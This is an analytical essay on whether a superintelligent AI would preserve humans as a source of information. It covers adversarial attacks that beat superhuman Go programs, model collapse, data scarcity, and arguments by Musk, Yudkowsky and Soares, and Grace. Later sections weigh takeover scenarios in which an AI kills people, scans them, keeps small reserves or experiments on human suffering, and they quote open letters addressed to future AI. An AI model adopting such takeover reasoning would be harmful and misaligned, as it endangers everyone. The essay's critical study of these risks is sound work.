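Evolution, childhood and culture, rather than the designer, shaped how people think, so people need not share the designer's mistakes. This independence is only partial, because AI systems learn from human writing and inherit some human errors. People also share many errors with one another, such as optical illusions. Even so, the designer did not control the process that produced human minds, and could not be sure of reproducing it from its own model.

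### The weakness in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, weaker players have exploited a mistake that a stronger one overlooked. In 2022 researchers trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that easily defeats the best human players. As Scientific American recounts, the attacking programs were otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat them, but they regularly beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudged. People could understand the method and copy it.

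One of the researchers, a Go expert, used the method to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, two programs that top professionals normally cannot beat. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the expert also won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo. The programs thus shared a weakness that they had not corrected by playing millions of games.

KataGo's developer later trained it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a modified attack still won more than half its games against an updated version, although a human could easily handle the positions involved. *Beyond the Board* describes three defences, one of which used a different type of neural network. Two of the defences stopped the original attack, but researchers found new strategies that could overcome all three. Finding these strategies took more computing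 power than attacking an undefended program.

This history suggests that a system much better than people can still make errors that people could spot. It also shows that changing a system's design may not remove a weakness. But programs found the original weakness and people copied them, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. A superintelligence could train its own attackers in the same way. Go makes this unusually easy because every game has a clear winner, so nobody had to judge whether the attackers had found a mistake.

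### Different kinds of intelligence

In *Complementary Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Julian Togelius argues that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. He compares each type of intelligence to a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction. Making an AI more capable lengthens its arrow but may add little in the direction of human intelligence. He gives the example of an early system that needed the equivalent of 38 days of play to learn each Atari game, whereas a person usually needs less than an hour. After a small change to the game's colours, such a system could no longer play.

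Togelius is right that a single scale hides such differences, but his geometry does not guarantee that people have a role. Suppose a machine's arrow is ten times as long as a person's and points 60 degrees away from it. Its length in the human direction is 10 × cos 60°, or five times the person's. The machine would fall short of the person in that direction only if the angle were more than about 84 degrees. Togelius also proposes searching for types of intelligence that nobody has imagined. If that search succeeded, it could produce the varied AI minds that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

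Some of his evidence may also become outdated quickly. In April 2026 he wrote that few if any truly novel insights could be directly attributed to language models, despite their vast knowledge. If Anthropic's account of its enzyme discovery is right, a model produced such an insight within five months.

In a November 2025 talk summarised in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl argued that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent because they can do things no individual can. He warned that AI systems cut off from people lack the feedback they need to stay stable. His example of a successful collective was Kaizen, the Japanese manufacturing system, in which workers who received carefully chosen information about the whole production process found better ways to do their own part.

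Weyl's argument is convincing for systems that serve people, because people notice when such systems fail them. It is weaker for an AI with other goals, which could get feedback from sensors and experiments. The Kaizen workers may also have contributed mainly local knowledge, such as where a part tended to jam, rather than a different way of reasoning.

To better test whether people offer a distinctive perspective, researchers could give people and a varied set of AI systems the same information and ask them questions whose answers will later become known. The people would have to answer without AI help, because they might otherwise repeat the machines' mistakes. Researchers could then combine the AI systems' answers as well as possible and compare how much adding a person improves the results with how much adding another AI at the same cost does. The earlier finding that groups of physicians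 and language models diagnosed written cases better than groups of models alone is encouraging, but that study did not include models designed to disagree. If people continued to improve the results as the AI systems became more accurate and more varied, Togelius's view would have strong support.

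## Can AI go on improving without new human data?

Today's language models learned mostly from text that people wrote. This past dependence is consistent with the redundancy argument. A student who has learned arithmetic can add up a bill without her teachers' help, and an aggregate system might likewise do without people once it has absorbed their records. According to the measurement premise, the system could also collect any new data it needed more efficiently by itself. AI development is evidence against that premise only if AI systems stop improving, or get worse, without new human data.

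### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a neural network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network's estimates to match the moves the search preferred and the game's actual winner. This makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats over millions of games the program plays against itself.

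After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some of the corner sequences that professional Go players use, and later played previously unknown variations more often.

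People still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and a way to decide who had won. Later programs mastered Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules in advance, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, though they still had to be told the result. AlphaGo Zero could also produce about 19 genuine games a second, because a simulated game of Go is as real as one on a wooden board. Researchers can't produce real data this way in most subjects, such as medicine or bridge engineering.

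### From games to experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), want AI to return to this method. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They also argue that existing human data cannot capture new theorems and technologies.

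Silver and Sutton object to a common way of training language models, in which human experts judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system that learns to please such experts cannot discover a strategy they underrate. Silver and Sutton would rather reward the system for results, such as a pupil's exam marks or the measured strength of a new material. They imagine a system that learned to reason from people who lived 1,000 years ago. It might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and experiments could have corrected it, but imitating more people of that time would not have.

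This supports the measurement premise, but so far it is largely a forecast. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulations with exact rewards but did not go on to master open-ended problems in the real world. Part of the difficulty is that some rewards take a long time to measure. A machine can test an alloy's strength in minutes, but if a system were rewarded for slowing global warming, it might take years to find out whether a plan had worked.

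Both men now have companies that depend on the idea. Silver, who compares human data to a fossil fuel, runs Ineffable Intelligence, which is valued at $5 billion according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic data (training data that AI systems produce) "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, an AI would always have more to learn from the world, but people would be only one part of that world.

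### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, software can often check a model's answers immediately, so developers can train the model without showing it solutions. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. One example is AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton describe as the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

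The human proofs made up only about 0.1 per cent of the total, but they may have mattered a lot, because a model cannot learn from its successes until it has one. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, that chance is only 0.05 per cent. Human examples can raise a negligible success rate to a small one, after which the model can improve by itself. AlphaGo Zero did not need human examples because one side wins every game of Go, even when both play at random.

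The checking program also has to be very reliable. Suppose a model answers a hard problem correctly in 1 per cent of its attempts, and the program accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the examples the model learns from will be wrong. Programs that check formal proofs hardly ever make such errors, but the tests developers write for code can easily miss a bug.

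Mathematicians are finding it hard to write problems that the latest models cannot solve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, helps train models, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve within two years, enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT and sees the answer half an hour later. This is one man's account, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also notes AI's growing role in mathematical publications.

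Grechuk still chooses the problems, and somebody has to judge the answers. A program can take over the judging if the proof is formal and the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalizes it incorrectly, so that every odd number counts as prime, the program will approve a valid proof of a trivial claim. A person who knows the conjecture would spot the mistake, but so might an AI that has read thousands of papers about primes.

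Choosing which mathematical questions to pursue is harder to automate than checking proofs. A system could measure how many other results a theorem helps to prove, but a proof checker cannot show whether a question is interesting. If "interesting" means interesting to mathematicians, the standard depends partly on their opinions. An AI that used mathematics only to design better machines would not need those opinions.

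### Copies of copies

A model trained repeatedly on its own output, with no check on that output and no fresh data, tends to lose variety and accuracy. This is called model collapse.

Suppose heights in a population have an average of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. A statistician measures 100 people and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, by maximum likelihood, choosing the average and variance that make the measurements most probable. She then throws the measurements away, draws 100 new heights from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and so on.

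Each fit slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average, and the sample always lies closer to that than to the true average. If each sample contains n heights and the population's variance is σ², the expected variance after k generations is

(1 − 1/n)ᵏ σ².

With 100 heights in each sample, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent a generation, to about 37 per cent of the original after 100 generations. Unusual heights disappear first. If the average stays at 170 centimetres and the variance falls by that much, the share of people taller than 195 centimetres drops from about 1 in 160 to about 1 in 55,000.

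The expected variance understates the usual loss because a few runs in which the variance grows pull the average up. A typical run keeps only about 13 per cent of its variance. Correcting for the underestimate in each fit keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical run still loses almost two thirds of its variance. Each fit adds random errors, and nothing in the later samples can correct them because, by the data-processing inequality, those samples contain no information about the real population beyond what was in the first 100 measurements.

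Adding even a little real data changes the result dramatically.

| Data for each new fit | Expected variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 heights from the previous fit | 37% of the original |
| 90 heights from the previous fit and 10 new measurements | 95% |
| The first 100 measurements and all the heights generated since | 98% |

If the statistician keeps everything, the loss in generation k is only about 1/k² per cent, so the total loss never exceeds about 1.6 per cent, however long she continues.

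Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse with a 2024 paper in Nature. According to 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, they repeatedly trained models on AI-generated data, and within a few generations the models lost rare cases and produced nonsense. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data. But developers can keep their original data, and *SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which accumulating real data alongside synthetic data prevented collapse.

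Researchers still disagree about how well keeping real data in the training mix prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which errors levelled off as real and synthetic data accumulated, another that argues accumulation only delays collapse, and a third in which collapse persisted when the two were mixed. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a type of program often used to generate images, kept drifting even though 10 per cent of its training data in each generation was fresh.

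The height example is a milder case because its only errors come from small samples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists two other kinds, which arise when a model cannot represent the real data exactly or when training fails to find the best version of the model. The disagreement may also be partly about words, since someone could call a permanent loss of 5 per cent of the variance either a mild collapse or a stable result.

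It matters for the redundancy argument whether the remedy for model collapse needs new human data or only old data. In the last row of the table, the first 100 measurements were enough, so model collapse is mainly a reason to keep the archive. New measurements become necessary when the population changes, for instance if the next generation is taller, but the height example assumes that the population stays the same.

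### How much human text is left?

*Will we run out of data?*, published in 2024 by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the standard estimate of the remaining supply. It puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, or roughly 240 trillion words, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It gives an 80 per cent chance that developers will use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still mentions projections with the same dates, according to The Living Library.

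In 2022 Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later moved the date to about 2028, because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be better training data than expected and models could learn from the same text several times. Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has already exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). That is an exaggeration, since private messages remain largely unused and most languages have almost no text in the training data.

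Running out of new text would not immediately stop progress. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, though *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that this brings little benefit after about four passes. They can also build larger models without adding data. Epoch AI estimates that, before progress levels off, this could improve models as much as up to 100 times more computing power normally would.

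Another option is to have one model reword human text in many ways to train a new model. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that rewards the rewording model for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that the new model can still learn from. Rewording can help a model learn more of what the text contains, but it cannot supply an observation that nobody recorded.

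Epoch AI expects developers to overcome the shortage of human data as they invest more in synthetic data and in helping models learn more from less data. The AI Index is more cautious. According to The Living Library, it found that synthetic data has not yet fully replaced real data, particularly in the first and broadest stage of training, so human text remains important for now.

### What AI companies buy from experts

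AI companies also pay people to produce data they cannot find on the web. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers. Dagens PS reports that these experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. Other contractors grade a model's answers.

The business is growing fast. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 per cent of it came from AI model developers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that a competitor, Handshake, was earning money from AI training at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in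 January.

In November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in its network are being paid to train AI. Dagens PS puts the network at just over 100,000, a figure that also comes from Foody. Mercor says on its website that it pays more than $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour. That would buy about 36,000 hours of work a day, or eight hours each for about 4,500 people, so most of the five million cannot be working regularly.

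These purchases show that AI companies currently find it worthwhile to ask people, which is evidence that today's models do not satisfy the measurement premise. They are weaker evidence about the future, because once a model has learned from an expert's correction, its developer has no reason to pay for the same correction again. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) reports that Foody has written that people will teach AI agents to do a task once so that the agents can do it a million times.

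Developers are also looking for substitutes. Some researchers reportedly expect simulated software, in which a model can practise a task and get automatic feedback, to replace some human assessment. Mercor itself has bought Deeptune, which builds such simulations.

Foody nevertheless predicts that in ten years most jobs will largely consist of training AI. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but demand for human teachers could last if new tasks keep appearing. Suppose models master a tenth of the remaining kinds of task each year and 50 new kinds appear. The number still needing human teachers will settle at about 500, whatever the starting number. If models master half of them each year, it will settle at about 100, and it will fall to zero only if new tasks stop appearing.

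Foody points out that a model also needs to know how a specific company does a task, including its policies and standards of quality. This knowledge has to come from the company, and it changes whenever the company changes its rules. But an agent working inside the company could read the new policy and observe the results, so even here the need for human teachers may be temporary.

### When human judgement is the standard

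If a program or an experiment can show quickly and cheaply enough whether an answer is right, developers can replace human examples with more attempts by the system. People may have designed the test, but the system can use it without consulting them each time. This method cannot work the same way where people's reactions determine what counts as a good answer, as with the tone of a violin or the taste of a cake.

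Silver and Sutton accept this. The results they think a system could learn from include people's reports of whether they enjoyed a cake, how tired they feel after exercise and how much their head hurts. They distinguish such reports from an expert's opinion of an untried recipe. The expert can be wrong about whether people will like the cake, but someone who has eaten it and sincerely says she enjoyed it can hardly be mistaken.

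It is not yet clear how much work falls on each side of this line. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 public sets of AI tests with 923 American occupations and found that only 208 had a task with at least five test questions. Mercor sells tests like these, so it benefits from pointing out the gap. A task may also lack a test simply because nobody has written one.

A system can also learn to predict human judgements, as it could with the leather buyer who sorted hides by a rule she could not state. It could then try thousands of recipes on a simulated eater instead of a real one. But a search for the highest predicted score tends to pick recipes whose predicted scores are too high.

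Suppose the true appeal of different cake recipes has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so do the predictor's errors. If the system picks the recipe with the highest predicted score out of 1,000, that recipe will appear to be about 4.6 points better than average but will really be only about 2.3 points better. That is still an excellent cake, so the predictor is useful. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the chosen recipe's score would be about 0.03 points too high. But people have to taste some of the cakes to find out how large the errors are.

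Because people's tastes change, a system that bakes for them has to keep holding tastings, but a random sample of a thousand people would be enough to track what most of the others like.

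## Would a powerful AI keep people for what they know?

A system that bakes cakes for people has to keep some tasters, but only because it bakes for people. A powerful AI might have goals that have nothing to do with serving anyone. Some writers argue that even such an AI would spare humanity, because people are too valuable a source of information to destroy. Their argument needs four premises:

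1. The AI values knowledge.
2. People are a source of knowledge that it cannot replace.
3. Living, free people are the best form of that source.
4. Keeping them is worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same resources.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give only a 41 per cent chance that all four are true. If any of them is false, the AI might still spare people, but their knowledge would not be the reason.

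### Musk, Dekan and the letter writers

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of this view. When he presented his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this plan to programming an AI with moral rules, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in his critical reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

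Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that understanding the universe requires more intelligence and more kinds of it. Eliminating humanity, he argued, would free only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much like the ones the AI already had. The AI would lose the information associated with humanity and would never see how people developed. Musk called this a matter of probabilities, not certainties, and he did not expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

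Dekan reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Needs Us?*. He assumes a superintelligence would already have met most of its practical needs, so learning might become its main aim. He also thinks no simulation of humanity could be perfect, so he expects the AI to keep observing real humans.

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter to a future AI, written in the hope that the letter will end up in the training data of such systems. It draws on Alexey Turchin's earlier *Message to Any Future AI*. Much of the letter has little to do with knowledge. It warns, for instance, that the AI might be inside a test, or might one day meet aliens who distrust anything that killed its creators.

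Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and said more about what people contribute. He argues that a few people among the billions produce ideas very different from any before them, while the rest sustain the civilisation those few depend on. He adds that the way humans process information may complement the AI's, and he keeps the original letter's point that the AI may later want people for a reason it cannot foresee now. He asks only for a postponement, perhaps of hundreds of years. Another such letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, suggests that people could detect the AI's blind spots and asks it to improve their minds so that they can do this better.

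In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, James Miller, who co-wrote the 2023 letter, puts humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40 per cent. He says the best hope is that even an AI with the wrong goals might see a practical benefit in preserving people. The range is a cautious guess, not a calculation.

The redundancy argument also applies to a letter to a superintelligence, because an AI that reasons better than people can work out for itself whether it needs them. Chakrabarti concedes that the AI will probably know his arguments and be able to refute them. Turchin answers that he is writing for a young AI, one above human level but still improving itself. A commenter told him that people would obviously argue against their own extermination whether or not the argument was true. The AI therefore learns nothing from the plea, just as nobody learns anything from the factory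 manager who says every day that her machine is busy. It has to judge the reasons on their merits.

### What would a curious AI be curious about?

Almost any goal makes some knowledge useful, but an AI that wants knowledge only as a means will want only what its goal requires, which may have nothing to do with people. To protect people, the AI would have to value knowledge for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that chess programs win without any feeling of determination, and they expect that an AI could likewise investigate the world without feeling curious.

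Suppose the AI is curious anyway. A commenter on Dekan's essay objected that further digits of π also have to be computed, and added that the AI could use the atoms in people to compute those digits. Dekan replied that an AI could become superintelligent only by valuing the study of more and more complex things, and would therefore prefer people to π. This doesn't follow, since an AI can be good at studying complex things without preferring them.

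The reply also depends on what "complex" means. Alexander points out that, by the definitions of information theory, people are more complex than moon rocks but random noise is more complex than people. The violin maker's genome contains at most 12 billion bits. A generator producing a billion random bits a second would surpass that in 12 seconds, and the AI could run it forever. Logical depth, another measure of complexity, would rank a genome above noise, but useless things can also have high logical depth. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a similar flaw and would rank something people find very dull above people.

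An AI might also be curious about the wrong things. In one of Alexander's examples, the most complex and unpredictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form, so the AI grows a trillion fingers in vats. In another, developers reward an AI for exploring jungles and icy moons, but it learns to want knowledge of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve that by emptying the solar system, since no unknown atoms would remain.

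Developers would try to train the AI to be curious about the right things, but they do not yet have that much control. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of xAI's model, Grok. xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because it involved a line of written instructions and not a serious attempt to train curiosity, but it shows how far a model's behaviour can stray from what its developer intended. Musk told Patel that xAI was working on tools to trace such mistakes to their origin.

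Patel also objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered true things about nature, yet few people would conclude that they should have had more power. Musk answered that many of them were stuck in a system they did not believe in. That may excuse the physicists, but it doesn't link truth-seeking in physics to concern for people, and the survival argument depends on that link.

### Why curiosity is bad for fruit flies

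Alexander remarks that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this rarely ends well for the flies. The comparison is slightly less discouraging than he suggests, because laboratories have bred fruit flies continuously for more than a century. Curiosity can preserve a kind of animal, although it has not given individual flies long or pleasant lives.

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were in the way, and use the scans to run simulations. Most of these would be crude, like the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Once the AI had learned the general principles of intelligent life, it would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He is partly joking, but an AI could want the information people carry without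 wanting to keep the people themselves.

Whether scans would satisfy the AI depends on what it is curious about. If it wants to know what sort of thing people do, a realistic simulation of a town will supply examples about as well as a real town. But to find out what the actual inhabitants of Earth will do next, it has to wait and see, because small errors in the scans will soon make the simulated history diverge from the real one. Musk is relying on this second kind of curiosity, since his AI is curious about where humanity will go. That interest is much more specific than a wish to understand the universe.

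Even then, the AI would need people to be free only if captivity spoiled the information, as it sometimes would. An AI could not learn how societies develop by keeping people in tanks, just as a zoologist cannot learn how wolves hunt by feeding them in a cage. But a zoologist who wants to observe undisturbed wolves also has a reason not to treat their injuries, and an AI that left people alone to study them would have the same reason not to stop a plague.

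An AI that kept people for what they know might not leave them alone. Alexander suggests that it could find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. He points out that scientists have occasionally created colonies of very contented rats, learned what they wanted, and gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* imagined thousands of planets where real people live under a sky that is artificial beyond a certain distance. The inhabitants would think they were free, but an AI with that many planets could arrange a famine on one of them to see what difference it made.

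### How many people would be enough?

Most people would also be surplus to a study of humanity. If a share p of the population has some trait and an AI examines n people at random, the standard error of its estimate (the typical size of the sampling error) is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The error is largest for a trait that half the population has.

| People the AI keeps | Share of humanity | Standard error |
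|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 80 million | 5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 0.5 points |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 0.05 points |
| 8 billion | Everyone | 0.0006 points |

In the last row, everyone now alive counts as a sample of human beings in general. Increasing the sample from 10,000 people to eight billion reduces the error by half a percentage point, and few questions need an answer that exact. An AI that wanted a separate sample of 10,000 speakers for each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would keep at most 70 million people, which is less than 1 per cent of humanity. The actual number would be lower, because many languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers.

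Chakrabarti's point about exceptional people is a good answer to this calculation. Suppose one person in 100 million has ideas of a kind that nobody else has. A population of eight billion contains about 80 such people at any time. A reserve of 10,000 people would produce one every 10,000 generations on average, or roughly every 300,000 years. Exceptional people also need the rest of the population, as Chakrabarti says, because a gifted mathematician in a village without schools is unlikely to prove anything.

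How much the answer protects people depends on the kind of ideas they have. If the ideas are theorems or designs for engines, an AI that reasons better than people can presumably find them itself, and would not keep eight billion people in order to wait for 80 of them. If they are new religions, styles of music or political movements, the AI is interested in the fact that people had them and in what others then made of them. No sample taken today contains those events, and a small reserve would have a different and probably much duller history. An AI therefore has reason to keep a large, free population if it is curious about human culture in particular and expects to stay curious for a very long time.

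An AI could also try to produce exceptional people by cloning those it already had, or by breeding people for the traits that made them unusual, as farmers have done with animals for centuries.

### Eggs, symmetry and truth

Yudkowsky and Soares use farm animals to show what can happen to beings that are useful to others. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, begins with the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love people because they are good at simplifying. To make the flaw easier to see, Yudkowsky and Soares replace simplicity with symmetry. People are symmetrical, and they make car wheels, which are even more symmetrical. But an AI that loved symmetry could rearrange people's atoms into far more symmetrical objects, or into factories that made such objects faster than people do.

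Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI prizes an odd kind of symmetry that only people have. It would still do better by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the copies using few resources. Similarly, chickens are currently the most efficient way to make eggs, and farmers who care mainly about the number of eggs keep them in miserable conditions. Breeders have also produced some chickens with breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. Companies are now trying to make beef without cows, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there will be far fewer cows if the companies succeed.

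Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people find them useful. The survival argument might likewise secure people's survival without securing them good lives. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* feared that persuading an AI to keep people for its own purposes could lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of lives not worth living.

The analogy between eggs and information is imperfect. Caging a hen doesn't make its eggs worse to eat, but caging people would limit what they could tell an AI, because they could no longer notice which corner of a field floods or start a political movement. An AI that wanted human knowledge would therefore have some reason to let people live ordinary lives, but no reason to make those lives good beyond what kept the information coming.

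Musk and his critics also disagree about what to compare people with. Musk told Patel that people are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that they are less interesting than what the AI could turn them into, and that it could build a million varieties of robot instead of a million copies of one. A commenter on Dekan's essay argued more generally that things created to be interesting will be more interesting than things that happen to exist, and that people are relics, like rocks. Musk's point about variety does show that the millionth identical robot is worth less than the only humanity, but an AI that values variety has better options than identical robots.

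### Would it cost too much?

Chakrabarti argues that the AI would give up very little by leaving people alone. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar panels would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for the planet. Turchin similarly argues that preserving people has a small value, but one larger than the extremely small value of the atoms in their bodies.

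People are more likely to be worth keeping if keeping them takes few resources, but the AI could choose something between keeping a free civilisation and keeping nothing. The following figures are invented, with value and resource use in the same units.

| What the AI keeps | Value of the information | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and scans | 90 | 1 | 89 |
| Records and 10,000 people in a reserve | 97 | 3 | 94 |
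| Records and a free civilisation | 100 | 20 | 80 |

In this example the AI chooses the reserve, even though a free civilisation is the best source and is worth five times what it costs. The civilisation's information is worth only 3 more than the reserve's, so the AI would choose the civilisation only if it cost less than 6. Chakrabarti may be right that the cost would fall that low once the AI had the resources of a whole solar system. At the beginning, however, its factories and power stations would all be on Earth, where people use the land and can interfere, so sparing people would cost the most when the AI first had the power to decide.

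The value of the information also falls as the AI learns. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* argues that an AI should keep people because it does not yet know what it might want from them. A commenter replied in the role of an AI that cares only about making squiggles. This AI would probably keep people in some form at first, since doing so would take few resources, but it would eventually settle on the best strategy for making squiggles. "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long," the commenter wrote, unless there was a more concrete reason why people were good for squiggles.

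### Replies that protect records more than people

An AI's need to check its simulations against real people would protect only as many people as the checks required. The AI could also do much of the checking with old data by giving a simulation everything known up to 2019 and comparing its output with what people did in 2020.

Destroying people is irreversible and sparing them is not, so caution favours sparing them. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* adds that bringing humanity back would take substantial resources and that the resurrected would have little reason to trust whoever had killed them. But it also asks an AI that is determined to kill everyone to make sure it could restore them later. An AI could grant that request with frozen cells, brain scans and a good library. The people it revived might be new people or copies, and those who died would have gained nothing unless a copy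 of a person is that person. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to keep records and samples, which take few resources to store, than to keep eight billion people, who need the surface of a planet.

Other civilisations might want to know about Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares think this interest offers the most plausible way for humanity to live on after a superintelligence takes over, though they do not call it a happy one. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they imagine an AI that keeps a record of the people it has killed. Its probes meet distant aliens, some of whom buy a copy and run digital humans for their own purposes. Only the record has to survive for this trade to happen. Chakrabarti's suggestion that studying humanity could prepare the AI to meet other evolved species is likewise mainly a reason to keep a thorough archive.

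The letters contain another argument about aliens that does favour living people. Aliens might judge an AI by how it treated its creators, and might be able to tell the original population from one that the AI had recreated. Sparing people would then help the AI's reputation, but this argument does not depend on what people know.

### Could people trade with an AI?

People who expect an AI to bargain with humanity are often told that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, counters that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, looking for smoke inside walls or chasing other insects off crops, and that we can't force them to do it. She estimates that an ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. An employer might have to pay $5 to attract the colony away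 from its own foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, the colony could move about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. An hour of light cleaning by a person costs around $35 in the United States.

According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what the job is or that they will be paid. An AI can talk to people, so this obstacle would not exist. Even someone with no useful skill could make a deal to move out of the way.

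Her argument works especially well for information. A stronger party can take land or metal, but it cannot easily take what a factory buyer noticed this morning and has told nobody, and the buyer might lie if threatened. As long as an AI cannot read such information from brains or sensors, it has a reason to bargain with the people who have it.

The usual objection is that a superintelligence could replace its trading partner. In Grace's example, a robot that swept the floor for $4 a day would put the ants out of work. Economists point out that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should hire him anyway, because typing would take time from her legal work. But that reason no longer applies if she can make a copy of herself for less than his wages. An AI can copy itself, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that it could also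 design other minds to suit the job.

Grace concedes that people may one day be less useful to AI systems than talking ants could be to us. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep a number of niche uses for some time afterwards. That seems right, and it could matter a great deal while an AI still depended on human engineers, miners and informants. But these uses would not protect people once the AI had built cheaper replacements. Needing information from people might even lead the AI to build those replacements sooner, because people can refuse to talk.

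### An AI that cares a little

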